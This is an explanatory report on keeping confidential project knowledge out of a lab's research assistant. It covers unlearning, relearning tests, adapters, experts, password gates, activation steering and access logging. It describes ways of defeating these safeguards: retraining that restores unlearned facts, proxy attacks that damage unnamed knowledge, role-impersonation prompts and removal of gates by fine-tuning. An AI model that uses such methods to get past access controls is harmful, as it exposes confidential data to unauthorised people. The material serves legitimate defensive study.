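In most companies, few employees can train a language model. At an AI lab it is ordinary work, and many of the people who lose access to a project will know how to do it. The usual test for this case comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

They start from a definition of removal for a single fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the correct year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after proper unlearning should show no predictable difference. In symbols,

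I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U the unlearning method and I the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, and split them at random into a larger set T and a smaller set V.
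2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on T alone.
4. Ask it about V.

Retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V. If retraining restores the model's correct answers about V, those facts were still in its weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was blocking them. Dana could be in a similar position, because she may have kept forty of project A's documents. Those forty would be T, and the other 260 would be V.

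Deeb and Roger used a version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, with eight billion weights. They had 628 questions in T and 157 in V, and tried gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU and training on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5 percent. Their measure of failure was

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

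For facts learned in the model's original training, including dates of historical events, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge, the recovery rate was above 88 percent with every method. The 88 percent that other researchers often cite is therefore a minimum, and it includes lucky guesses. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25 percent on average, so if the original model scored 70 percent, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 36 percent (25/70).

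The result was very different for facts learned in fine-tuning, which is how the example lab's documents entered its assistant. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years, then unlearned them. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35 percent with the other two methods. In a separate check, a model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2 percent on V after training on T. So if the fine-tuned model originally knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate below 35 percent is about what a model that never learned them would get, and those two methods may have removed almost all of that knowledge.

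That is the most encouraging result for a lab in this literature, but it comes from one set of invented birthdays, and Yu and colleagues got a worse result with facts that the model had also learned by fine-tuning. The difference may be due to what the model had to keep. In the birthday test it had to keep unrelated exam questions, while in K-Bench it had to keep the same four details about 4,000 other people. Projects B and C resemble each other much as the people's details in K-Bench do.

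Unlearning works better on material added in fine-tuning, but a lab can instead redo the fine-tuning without those documents. It needs unlearning mainly for material from the model's original training, where Deeb and Roger recovered nearly everything after unlearning.

### Defences against retraining

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the recoveries and a defence based on it. They analysed the numbers inside a model as it processed the removed text, and found that a few directions account for most of the variation. Text on many subjects shares these directions. Unlearning mainly shifts the model along them, and retraining on T pushes the model back along the same ones, so V returns together with T. For a direction in which the representations have variance σ², they estimate that after n steps of retraining

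share of the change undone ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²n)

where c is a constant. If cσ² is 1, three steps undo 95 percent of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, three steps undo 3 percent.

Their defence, minor component unlearning, subtracts the dominant directions before computing the loss, so the changes fall mostly on directions that are slow to recover. They tested it on Llama 3.1 with the T and V split. In the table, "combined" means their method plus two others, one that disrupts the outputs of certain layers and one that filters the dominant directions out of each training step. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam that tests general knowledge. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

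| Removed material | Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack questions | None | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| | RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| | Combined | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| Hazardous biology | None | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| | RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| | Combined | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Dates of events | None | 68.4 | – | 65.1 |
| | RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
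| | Combined | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

On the cyberattack questions, the original model scored 32.6 points above guessing. Retraining recovered 91 percent of that margin after RMU and 20 percent after the combined method. The combined method's result is a large improvement on what Deeb and Roger found, and for hazardous biology the method left almost nothing for retraining to recover.

Most of the gain came from filtering the training steps. Adding the new loss to RMU without the filtering lowered the cyberattack score after retraining only from 54.6 to 53.9. But a control supports the explanation. When the researchers removed 32 random directions, retraining raised the score by 17.7 points, compared with 5.7 points when they removed the dominant directions.

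The results also depend on settings that a lab would have to choose. On hazardous biology, subtracting two directions left 36.7 percent after retraining, while subtracting four left 24.3 percent. The lab could find the right number of directions only by attacking its own model. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their work focuses on retraining, and that rephrased questions and compressed weights may require further defences.

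Earlier claims of this kind have failed. Deeb and Roger tested a model designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and after trying a wide range of training settings, they recovered as much from it as from fine-tuning the original model. Until outsiders have tried equally hard to break the 2026 methods, the scores in the table are best read as results against one attack.

A harsher test retrains the model on the removed material itself. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that scored 0.97 in one TOFU comparison, ahead of seven others, with another language model as the judge. Both *BLADE* and the runner-up, PDU, did worse after the researchers retrained the models on the forget set for a single pass. The retraining could have taught the facts again, so this doesn't prove that they were still there. But someone who still has the documents can put them back into the assistant with little training.

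### People who hold a copy of the weights

A person with a copy of the weights can question and retrain the model for as long as they like without the lab seeing any of it. Filters outside the model, such as the one in K-Bench that garbles questions, don't protect the copy because its holder can leave them out.

Unlearned information can return without an attack. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which storing the weights with fewer digits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, brought back supposedly removed information. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks undid the unlearning. A coding team that fine-tuned the lab's unlearned assistant could restore its knowledge of project C without knowing it had been removed, so the lab would have to repeat its checks on every model made from the unlearned one.

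A copy of the model made before the unlearning still contains everything. Comparing that copy with the unlearned version can also help an attacker reconstruct the deleted data, according to work cited in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). If the five remaining readers of project C keep the old model, the lab has to guard it more closely after releasing the unlearned version.

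The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by access in a similar way, and notes that most published tests assume an attacker who can only ask the model questions. None of the three families of methods it reviews in depth produced a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. Shankar and colleagues consider anything short of that inadequate for hazardous knowledge. The same standard probably applies to a lab's most valuable secrets once the weights have left its control, but suppressing the knowledge may be enough when people can reach the model only through a chat window with usage limits.

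### What removal costs the rest of the model

Unlearning can damage abilities that nobody wanted to remove. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, RMU alone cut the MMLU score from 65.1 percent to between 45.5 and 56.8 percent, a severe loss for a research assistant. The combined method lowered the score by at most 1.3 points.

Unlearning that does more damage to the knowledge a model should keep doesn't necessarily remove more of the targeted knowledge. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the kept material dropped to 25 percent, retraining still brought back most of the removed dates.

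A damaged model can appear to have unlearned secrets. When Yu and colleagues loaded a set of fine-tuned weights that had never contained the secrets, the agent stopped with a format error on 92.8 percent of questions and leaked nothing because it produced nothing useful. Under one unlearning method, the agent failed to finish 43.5 percent of its runs on people it was meant to forget and 58 percent on people it should still have been able to describe. Yu and colleagues therefore give credit for forgetting only if the agent still works.

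Broad exams can miss damage to one particular subject, and Li and colleagues showed that an attacker could cause such damage on purpose. Models store many things in overlapping patterns, so changing what a model holds about one person, place or idea can change what it holds about another, even if the two have nothing obvious in common. The researchers looked for pairs with nearly identical internal representations, then requested the removal of one item to damage the other, which no request named. They call this a proxy attack.

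A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Scores fell by an average of 0.331 for the unnamed targets and 0.082 for unrelated items. In the worst case, a group of targets fell from 0.850 to 0.281. The usual check would have missed these losses because it tests only the items on the removal list. An attacker can find suitable items without the model's weights, since a smaller model from the same family also identified some that worked.

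In a lab, only a few insiders could carry out this attack, because the attacker would need a say in what gets removed. Accidental damage is a wider concern, but the evidence suggests it is milder. When Li and colleagues picked the same number of items at random, the targets lost only 0.052. The documents of a single project aren't a random selection, though, and nobody has measured how removing a project affects related knowledge. A sensible precaution is to list the subjects that must survive, including the assistant's safety training, and test each one before and after unlearning.

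Repairing the damage from unlearning tends to bring back what the lab removed. In one test with a Llama model, gradient ascent cut the target's score from 0.842 to 0.498, and the researchers' repair method raised it to 0.800. Unlearning had also cut the score of the removed items from 0.830 to 0.377, but the repair raised it to 0.590, undoing nearly half of the removal. Li and colleagues describe the removed items as still suppressed, which is generous given those figures.

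### Invented authors and research know-how

Most of these results come from models with between one and fourteen billion weights and from facts that are easy to separate from a model's other knowledge. TOFU contains biographies of 200 invented authors, and a model can forget an author's birthplace without any effect on its other abilities. WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, is closer to a lab's problem because dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology. But it uses multiple-choice questions, and Yoon and colleagues point out that it measures whether a capability has dropped and doesn't define a set of training documents to remove.

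Project C's documents might record that a certain mix of data made training unstable, along with the team's explanation. The assistant would have to lose that finding but keep everything it needs to help project B with unstable training. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark for this kind of overlap between what a model should lose and keep, but most of the defences above have been tested on material where the two are easier to separate.

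The relearning test also works poorly for know-how. It needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, and Deeb and Roger say that it can't measure the removal of a skill such as coding, because practising some of the skill teaches the rest. Yoon and colleagues raise a related problem with what they term derived capabilities. If a model learned general mathematical reasoning from worked solutions, its failure to reproduce those solutions doesn't show that their influence is gone. Similarly, if C's reports made the assistant better at planning experiments, the retraining standard would also require it to lose that improvement, unless it would have learned the same from A and B.

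Unlearning can also reveal short secrets, such as which of two approaches worked. With only two possible answers, a model that always avoids the right one reveals it. A model that refuses only on certain subjects shows a curious colleague where to look.

The example lab could still run a useful test on project C. It would write questions with specific answers, such as settings and measured results, and put those from 240 documents in T and those from 60 in V. It would then retrain three models on T: the unlearned assistant, the assistant as it was before unlearning, and a model that never saw C. The third shows how much of V a model can infer from T. If u, o and n are the three scores on V, the share that survived unlearning is about

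(u − n) / (o − n)

If the unlearned model scores 75 percent, the old assistant 90 and the newcomer 40, the unlearned model has kept 70 percent of the old assistant's lead over the newcomer. The lab should then treat it as if it still contained project C. If the newcomer scores almost as well as the old assistant, the documents overlap too much for the test to be informative.

The best model for the third role is one fine-tuned on A and B alone, and a lab that has it can give it to the 35 people and skip the unlearning. The test is more useful for trying out a method the lab is considering for its original training data, where it has no such replacement model. Even then, a good result would be limited evidence, because Deeb and Roger found that tests on fine-tuned facts can make a method look more robust than it is on facts from original training.

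## Can a model be trained so that parts of its knowledge can be switched off?

Yes, if the developer divides up the knowledge before training. Researchers have built models in which a separate part learns each body of documents, so the developer can leave out one part and keep the rest. These models lose some ability to combine what different parts have learned, and most experiments use public text and fairly small models.

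Other designs look similar from the outside but leave the knowledge in the model, behind a gate that makes the model withhold it unless the user is cleared for it. The lab can delete project C's knowledge if it is in its own removable file, but a gated model has no such file, so the secrets are safe only as long as no question gets past the gate. Some researchers avoid both arrangements by training models to look up specific facts in a database, so that the weights never have to hold them.

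### Training on separate shards

In SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a method by Bourtoule and colleagues, the developer splits the training data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each. Software then combines the models' answers to each question, for example by majority vote. To remove a document later, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This is exact unlearning, because no other model was trained on the document. Within a shard, the developer can also add the data in slices and save a checkpoint after each, which shortens the retraining.

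With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining on 5 percent of the data. If r requests fall at random on n shards, the expected share of the shards that the developer must retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^r

With 20 shards, 20 requests are expected to affect 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, of the shards, which is about 13. After 60 requests the share is 95 percent, and sharding avoids almost no retraining.

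Closing a whole project would take more retraining if the example lab had spread its 900 documents at random over 20 shards. Each shard would hold about fifteen documents from project C, so the lab would have to retrain all twenty models. It should instead give each project its own shards. With 18 shards of 50 documents, six for each project, the lab can close C by switching off six models, without retraining any. To remove a single memo from C, it would retrain one model on the remaining 49 documents.

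Majority voting doesn't suit a research assistant, however. It works when every shard holds similar examples, as in photo-sorting software. If only one document records why a team halved its learning rate in March, only one of the 18 models has learned the reason, and the other 17 will outvote it. The assistant needs a way to find the model that learned the answer.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, say that exact unlearning is practical only for very small models. That seems right for large models trained as a whole, but a developer can also train small parts separately and attach them to a large model that has never seen the confidential documents.

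### One adapter per project

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original model's weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large grid of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, B and A:

W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so together they hold 262,144 weights, or 1.6 percent as many as W. Removing BA restores the original model exactly.

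In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained one adapter for each group of documents with the same access rules. They also fitted a small statistical model that uses a question's embedding to estimate which adapters are most likely to help. For each question, the software ranks the adapters, skips those the user isn't cleared for and attaches the highest-ranked of the others to the base model. Because each adapter contains knowledge from only one group of documents, the lab can give it the same access control list as those documents.

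The researchers tested this on about a million web pages from 21 websites, treating each website as a separate access group. They gave each model the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 4 is equivalent to an even choice among four words.

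| Base model | All adapters available | Right adapter withheld | Best three adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1,456 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 43.0 |

Withholding the right adapter made perplexity roughly four to 22 times higher. The software attached the next-best adapter in its place, which came from another website, and that unsuitable adapter may have caused part of the increase. Comparing the result with the base model alone would have been a cleaner test. Even with every adapter available, the software picked the right one only 69 to 81 percent of the time.

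Removing documents also worked. The researchers deleted pages from an adapter's training set and retrained the adapter, and perplexity on those pages rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8. Retraining one adapter took as little as an eightieth of the computing time needed to fine-tune on the whole collection.

The table's last column shows the weakness. The right adapter was among the best three at least 93 percent of the time, but in three of the four models, averaging those three gave worse predictions than withholding the right one. Using one adapter per project would therefore work badly for a manager with several projects, though it would work well for a researcher on one.

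Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, compared three ways to serve such a manager. When they switched on the adapters for all the permitted projects and averaged their effects, performance collapsed with more than two adapters. Merging the adapters' weights into one adapter beforehand was more robust, but performance still fell as they merged more. Training a separate adapter for each mix of permissions, on all the documents it covers, worked best.

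That brings back the problem of needing one model for every mix of clearances. An adapter takes much less compute to train than a full model, but to withdraw one report from project A, the lab would still have to retrain every adapter whose mix includes A.

Jayaraman and colleagues also describe an audit that a lab could run on the day Dana changes projects. The auditor signs in as someone cleared for project A and asks questions about A, then signs in as someone cleared only for project B and asks the same questions. The system passes if

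score with access to A − score without access to A ≥ α

where α is a margin that the auditor sets in advance. A large gap doesn't prove that the person without access learns nothing, though. As in a test of unlearning, the lab needs a model that never saw the documents for comparison. Here it can put the questions to the base model without any adapter and check that the person without access does no better than that.

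### Experts that can be left out

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a model with much larger removable parts, which they released in July 2025. It is a mixture of experts, a common design in which each layer of the model contains several blocks of weights called experts. A small component called a router chooses which of them process each word. Developers normally train all the experts together. Shi and colleagues trained them separately, as follows:

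1. They trained a model with seven billion weights on public web text.
2. For each private collection of documents, they added one expert, which started as a copy of the public expert. They trained it on that collection alone and kept the public model's weights fixed.
3. They gave each expert a router embedding, a list of numbers that starts as an average of the embeddings of some of its documents and is then adjusted in training.
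4. They put all the experts side by side in one model, along with their router embeddings.

If x is the list of numbers that represents a word at some layer, r_i is the router embedding of expert i and b_i is a small correction, the router gives that expert the score

r_i · x + b_i

The highest-scoring experts process the word, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by score. To leave out a collection, the developer removes its expert and its router embedding, and the rest of the model works without further training.

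The shared public model keeps the separately trained experts compatible. When the researchers trained each expert without it, the merged model's average score on a set of standard tests fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The full version has the public expert and seven others, trained on stand-ins for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion weights, with 20 billion active at a time. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news stories but stayed about the same at other tasks.

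News was an easy case, because the public model alone scored 76.0 on that task and the full model 80.7. On maths, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5, so leaving out the maths expert would probably lower performance far more. A lab's confidential project is more like maths, since its documents contain things the public model can't have learned elsewhere.

Even with every expert in use, a model with separately trained experts scored lower than one trained on all the data together. In a version with four collections, it averaged 47.8, while the jointly trained model averaged 51.5 with about twice the computing work. The gap was largest in coding (17.3 against 27.0). A jointly trained model given the same amount of computing as the separate experts, and so half the data, averaged 46.3, slightly below them.

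Shi and colleagues guarantee that removing an expert removes all trace of its data, since no other weights were trained on that data. An optional last step weakens this guarantee. The researchers train software to recognise public documents that resemble each private collection, then tune all the router embeddings together on those documents. Because the choice of documents depended on the private data, the remaining router embeddings keep a trace, probably a faint one, of a removed expert's data. A lab could avoid this by skipping the step, which added only 1.1 points to the full model's average.

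The removed expert is still a sensitive file. Shi and colleagues gave several models the openings of 10,000 maths documents and counted how often at least one of ten attempts reproduced the next passage almost word for word. The public model, which had never seen the documents, did so for 0.1 percent of them, compared with 1.6 percent for the maths expert on its own and 0.7 percent for the merged model. The test did not count facts that a model could give in its own words. When the lab closes project C, it should lock or delete C's expert as carefully as it does the documents.

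For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect the weights. This limit would undermine the purpose of a lab's assistant, which is supposed to learn what individual reports found.

The size of a project matters too. Each FlexOlmo expert was trained on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Project C comes to only about 1.8 million words, at twenty passages per document and about 300 words per passage, so an adapter is more realistic.

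### Gates that open with a password

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, trained a model's weights to unlock protected knowledge when the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's question) contains a secret key of ten random tokens. They built the training examples from pairs of replies. For questions about protected knowledge, the full answer was preferred over a refusal when the key was present, and the refusal was preferred when it was absent. For public questions, the full answer was always preferred.

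Training then minimised, for each pair,

−log σ(β log(p_w / q_w) − β log(p_l / q_l))

where p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and rejected replies, q_w and q_l are the probabilities before this training, β is a fixed setting and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply gains probability compared with the rejected one.

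They tested three versions of Meta's Llama models on two kinds of protected knowledge, medicine in general and facts about a tenth of the invented authors in the unlearning benchmark TOFU. With the key, the models answered about as well as ordinarily fine-tuned models. The F1 scores for correctly answering or refusing were at least 99.75 percent for medicine and between 97 and 99 percent for the invented authors.

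Some models leaked a lot despite these nearly perfect scores. The published figures for the protected authors are consistent with a test of 4,400 questions, made up of 3,600 public questions, 400 about protected authors asked with the key, and the same 400 asked without it. On that assumption, the smallest model answered about 69 (17 percent) of the 400 questions it should have refused, the Llama 3 model about 43 (11 percent), and the largest model about five (1 percent). These failures barely affect the F1 score because most of the test questions are public. Similar arithmetic for medicine gives a leak rate of less than 1 percent.

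The author test is closer to a lab's problem, because software can easily distinguish a medical question from one about travel, but a question about project C may look much like one about project B.

The researchers also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every protected question. This is hard to reconcile with the leaks when no key was present, unless random tokens themselves make refusal more likely.

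The design has one fixed key and two levels of access. If Dana knew the key, the lab could shut her out only by retraining the model with a new one. It would be better for the assistant's software to insert the key, so that the lab could withdraw access by changing a list. Three projects would need three keys, and the researchers leave multiple keys to future work. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), another study of permission-trained models, warns that models may appear to respect access limits and then fail on real data or detailed policies.

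### Steering a model while it runs

Other researchers leave the weights unchanged and change the model's internal numbers, called activations, as it processes a question. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that the same question produces different activations in a model's middle layers depending on the permissions that accompany it (*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). They averaged the activations for each role in a company to get an "anchor" for that role.

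When somebody asks a question, the software measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that person's role. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the software refuses. In between, it changes the activations h to

h + α(c_p − h) − β × sum over forbidden roles j of (c_j − h)

where c_p is the anchor for the person's own role, c_j is the anchor for a role whose information they may not see, and α and β set the strength. This pulls the activations towards what the person may see and pushes them away from what they may not.

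The researchers tested it on three models with seven or eight billion weights, using 11,000 questions about five company departments. The violation rate, which counts restricted terms in the replies, was 0.5 to 0.9 percent, compared with 1.8 to 3.3 percent when the prompt only stated the access rules. Prompts in which a user pretended to have another role got past the controls in 8 to 10 percent of cases, compared with 28 to 31 percent with rules in the prompt. If each attempt independently had a 9 percent chance of success, a user would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts.

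A count of restricted terms could miss paraphrases. The researchers also did not fine-tune the models on the departments' documents, so the results are weak evidence that steering can hide facts learned in training.

Several of the same researchers extended this idea in *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They found that changing a user's permissions shifts the activations mostly along a few directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 percent of the variation. Their software learns these directions and adjusts the activations only along them. They report that 0.0 to 2.5 percent of replies in tests on medical records disclosed restricted information.

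In those tests, the records were already in the prompt, so the software was controlling what the model repeated. When a person isn't allowed to see any of a document, a search filter that keeps it out of the prompt protects it better. Steering is more useful when someone is allowed to see only part of a document, such as the conclusions of a report but not its settings.

Wang and colleagues use retrieval to make a model withhold what it has learned. For each secret, they add a two-part entry to the document store. One part describes the subject so that searches find the entry, and the other tells the model to keep the subject confidential. When a question touches on the subject, the search puts the entry in the prompt and the model should decline to answer. They report that this still worked against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). They call the method behavioural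 unlearning and intend it to complement other kinds of unlearning, not replace them.

A lab could combine such entries with its existing permissions. For project C, the search software would return the confidentiality entry for the 35 people who have lost access, but not for the five who still have it. But as AWS warns, a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. If a question doesn't bring up the entry, the model would answer without that instruction. Together, the entries also list the subjects the lab most wants to hide, so the lab has to protect them too.

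### What a gate is worth against someone holding the weights

A gate gives little protection against someone who has a copy of the weights. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the anchors, assume that an attacker can't change the model's weights or policies. Wang and colleagues assume that users can't access the weights or use the model without its retrieval system. Both assumptions are reasonable for a chat window. But the steering software and the confidentiality entries, like other outside filters, are separate from the weights, so they don't protect a copy.

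SudoLM's gate is in the weights, so every copy of them includes it. Guessing the key isn't practical, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 keys of ten tokens. But someone with the weights can try to remove the gate by retraining the model. The gate is a trained tendency to refuse, and the relearning test showed that retraining can easily restore suppressed knowledge. Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM only against wrong keys, so its resistance to retraining is unknown.

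This limits where a gate is useful at an AI lab. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks of confidential training data to unauthorised users as a critical risk of fine-tuning. A gate can reduce the risk of leaks to people who only chat with the assistant, but researchers who can copy or train the model need a version that was never trained on the secrets. With removable parts, the lab can give them the base model and withhold project C's adapter.

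### Keeping facts out of the weights

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look up specific facts instead of memorising them. Later work calls these limited memory language models. A helper model first turns specific facts in the training text into three-part database entries, such as (Napoleon, date of birth, 15 August 1769), and inserts a lookup into the text where each fact appears.

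The model then trains on this text, but the looked-up values don't count towards its error:

loss = −average of log p over all words except the looked-up values

Training therefore rewards the model for generating the right lookup and for using the value afterwards, but never for predicting Napoleon's birthday. When somebody uses the finished model, it generates a lookup, and the software finds the closest entry by comparing embeddings and inserts the value into the text. To make the model forget a fact, the developer deletes the entry.

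The researchers built a database of 54.6 million entries from Wikipedia. Their largest model had 382 million weights. One test measured how many statements in generated biographies were supported by a trusted source. The model scored 31.9 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0 percent for a Llama 2 model about eighteen times larger.

In July 2026, Raeesi and Roed at Berkeley tested whether deleting a fact from its database makes such a model forget it. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, they asked about each fact under three conditions: with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and all lookups switched off. If the model still answers correctly with lookups off, the fact must be in the weights (or the model guessed). If it answers correctly after the deletion only when lookups are on, something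 else in the database supplied the answer.

They ran 12,228 such tests over thirteen databases, counting each phrasing of a question as a separate test. Before each test, they also deleted every entry that stated the same fact under another name. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11 percent of the time, or about 13 times.

That figure is impressive, but the models answered only a third to a half of the questions correctly even with the database intact, so they had fewer than 12,228 facts to forget. The audit also didn't test whether retraining would bring the facts back, so it can't rule out that traces of them remain.

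More of the deleted facts came back when lookups were on. Raeesi and Roed tested the published Wikipedia database and four kinds they built themselves. The last column below is the accuracy after deletion divided by the accuracy before it, a rough measure of how much survived.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion | Approximate share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Wikipedia database | 46% | 0.7% | 2% |
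| One plain entry per fact | 33% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Facts stored only under other names | 33% | 6.2% | 19% |
| Extra entries with the same subject and a different answer | 46% | 7.2% | 16% |
| Extra entries that lead to the same answer by another route | 33% | 13.6% | 41% |

Suppose somebody deletes a database entry saying that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States. If another entry calls it the seat of the US government, the search may return that one instead, and the model answers as before. How the researchers phrased the question mattered less, with 6.1 to 9.9 percent of answers surviving the deletion.

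A lab's records probably resemble the last row more than the Wikipedia database, because teams repeat the same result in reports, minutes and plans. To delete a result from project C, the lab would have to find every entry that leads to the same value, just as it would search other projects for close copies of C's passages. The database also relies on embeddings, so a deleted entry may stay on disk until a clean-up.

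These models have a narrower purpose than an internal assistant. Zhao and colleagues say long or unstructured knowledge is outside the scope of their work. A training setting fits into a three-part entry, but a team's explanation of why an experiment failed usually doesn't. The models are also far smaller than a lab's, and the researchers trained them from scratch on specially prepared text.

### The three events

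The table shows what the example lab would do under each design, assuming the lab trained one adapter, expert or gate per project.

| Design | Dana moves from A to B | Project C closes to all but five | The assistant loses clearance for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part per project | Switch her from A's part to B's | Restrict C's part to the five | Delete B's part |
| One adapter per mix of projects | Switch her from the A adapter to the B adapter | Move 35 people to adapters without C | Delete the four adapters that include B |
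| Password gate in the weights | Stop inserting A's key for her and start inserting B's | Stop inserting C's key for 35 people | Retire B's key, but B stays in the weights |
| Steering or confidentiality entries | Change her role | Change 35 roles | Block B for everyone, but B stays in the weights |
| Facts in a database | Change which entries her lookups can reach | Restrict C's entries and their close neighbours | Exclude or delete B's entries |

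Dana's move is easy to handle under every design, and it takes effect as soon as the software receives her new group. As with a search index, that update can take a while, and the lab still has to end her open chats.

When project C closes, its five remaining readers may also need help with A or B. If the lab trained one adapter per project, they would have to use C's adapter by itself or accept the poor results of combining adapters. An adapter for each mix of projects would help them as well as before. Either way, the other 35 people keep a working assistant, which they wouldn't if the lab had fine-tuned one model on all 900 documents.

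When the lab withdraws the assistant's clearance for B, it can delete B's adapter or gate it. Deleting the adapter, along with every copy and backup, leaves only weights that were never trained on B's documents. A gate only stops the assistant from using what it learned about B, which isn't enough if the lab withdrew clearance because B is too sensitive for any shared system.

### Knowledge that belongs to two projects

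All these designs assume that each document belongs to one project. Suppose teams A and B both had unstable training runs, and a report comparing the runs finds that a bad mix of data caused both problems. If the lab trains A's adapter on that report, B's results stay in the assistant after B's adapter is removed. If the lab trains B's adapter on it instead, removing that adapter also takes away a lesson that team A drew partly from its own work. FlexOlmo's guarantee has the same limit, because removing B's expert removes only what the model learned from B's collection, not what it learned about B's results from other collections.

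The lab could train an extra adapter on documents that draw on both projects and restrict that adapter to people cleared for both. When the assistant loses its clearance for B, the lab would also delete the extra adapter, including whatever it contains about A. With one extra adapter for each pair of projects, three projects could need three and ten could need 45, not counting any for documents that draw on three or more projects.

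Keeping the comparison out of training doesn't fully solve the problem, because a person cleared for both projects can still ask the assistant to make it. If the lab later trains on transcripts, it has to decide where the answer belongs. The least risky choice is to restrict each transcript to people cleared for every document that went into it, and to exclude from training any transcript that drew on more than one project. The lab then loses some of its most useful training material, since the people who compare projects are often the ones who notice what neither team could see alone.

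## What record is left of who learned what?

When an assistant looks documents up, the lab can log every passage it fetches and the account that made the request. If it answers from its weights instead, the only record is the question and the answer, and nobody can tell from these which document the answer came from. Neither record shows what the person took in, so the lab still has to work that out.

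### What one entry should hold

Suppose Dana, while still working on project A, asks the assistant why the team halved the learning rate in March. The search returns ten passages, so the software should write ten entries. One of them might look like this.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Dana's user ID, taken from her access token | Identifies the account that asked |
| Assistant | Research assistant, release 12, in a live chat | Separates her own questions from those of an agent working for her |
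| Document and version | A-112, version 3 | Identifies the text even after somebody edits the file |
| Passage | 6 of 20, with a fingerprint of its text | Narrows the disclosure to about 300 words |
| Time | 14 April, 10:32:07 | Places it before or after a change in her rights |
| Permission relied on | Project A group, from a list copied at 06:00 | Explains why the software allowed it |

The version matters because people edit documents. If Dana saw a draft of A-112 that gave the wrong reason for the change, and somebody corrected it a week later, an entry with only the file's name would make it look as if she had seen the right one. The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the passage, and changing a single letter of the passage changes the code. An investigator can use it to match the entry to the exact wording, so the log doesn't need to store that wording. After the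 lab deletes project C from the shared index, the fingerprints still match the originals that the five remaining readers keep.

The permission field can clear people as well as incriminate them. Suppose Dana moves to project B on 1 June, and an entry from 2 June shows that she received a passage from project A because the search used a group list copied on 31 May. The fault is that the system didn't refresh the list in time, and Dana may not have noticed which project the passage came from. Without the permission field, the entry would make it look as if Dana had been snooping.

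Blocked searches are harder to record. Software that filters results after the search can log the passages it removed. If it filters before the search, it never compares the question with the restricted passages, so a researcher who spends an afternoon probing for project C leaves only a series of poor results. To detect this, the lab would have to rerun saved questions against the whole index and count how many of the closest passages the researcher wasn't allowed to see.

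The log takes little storage. If forty people each ask 25 questions a day and each question retrieves ten passages, the log grows by 10,000 entries a day. At 300 bytes each, that is 3 megabytes.

### From fetched to learned

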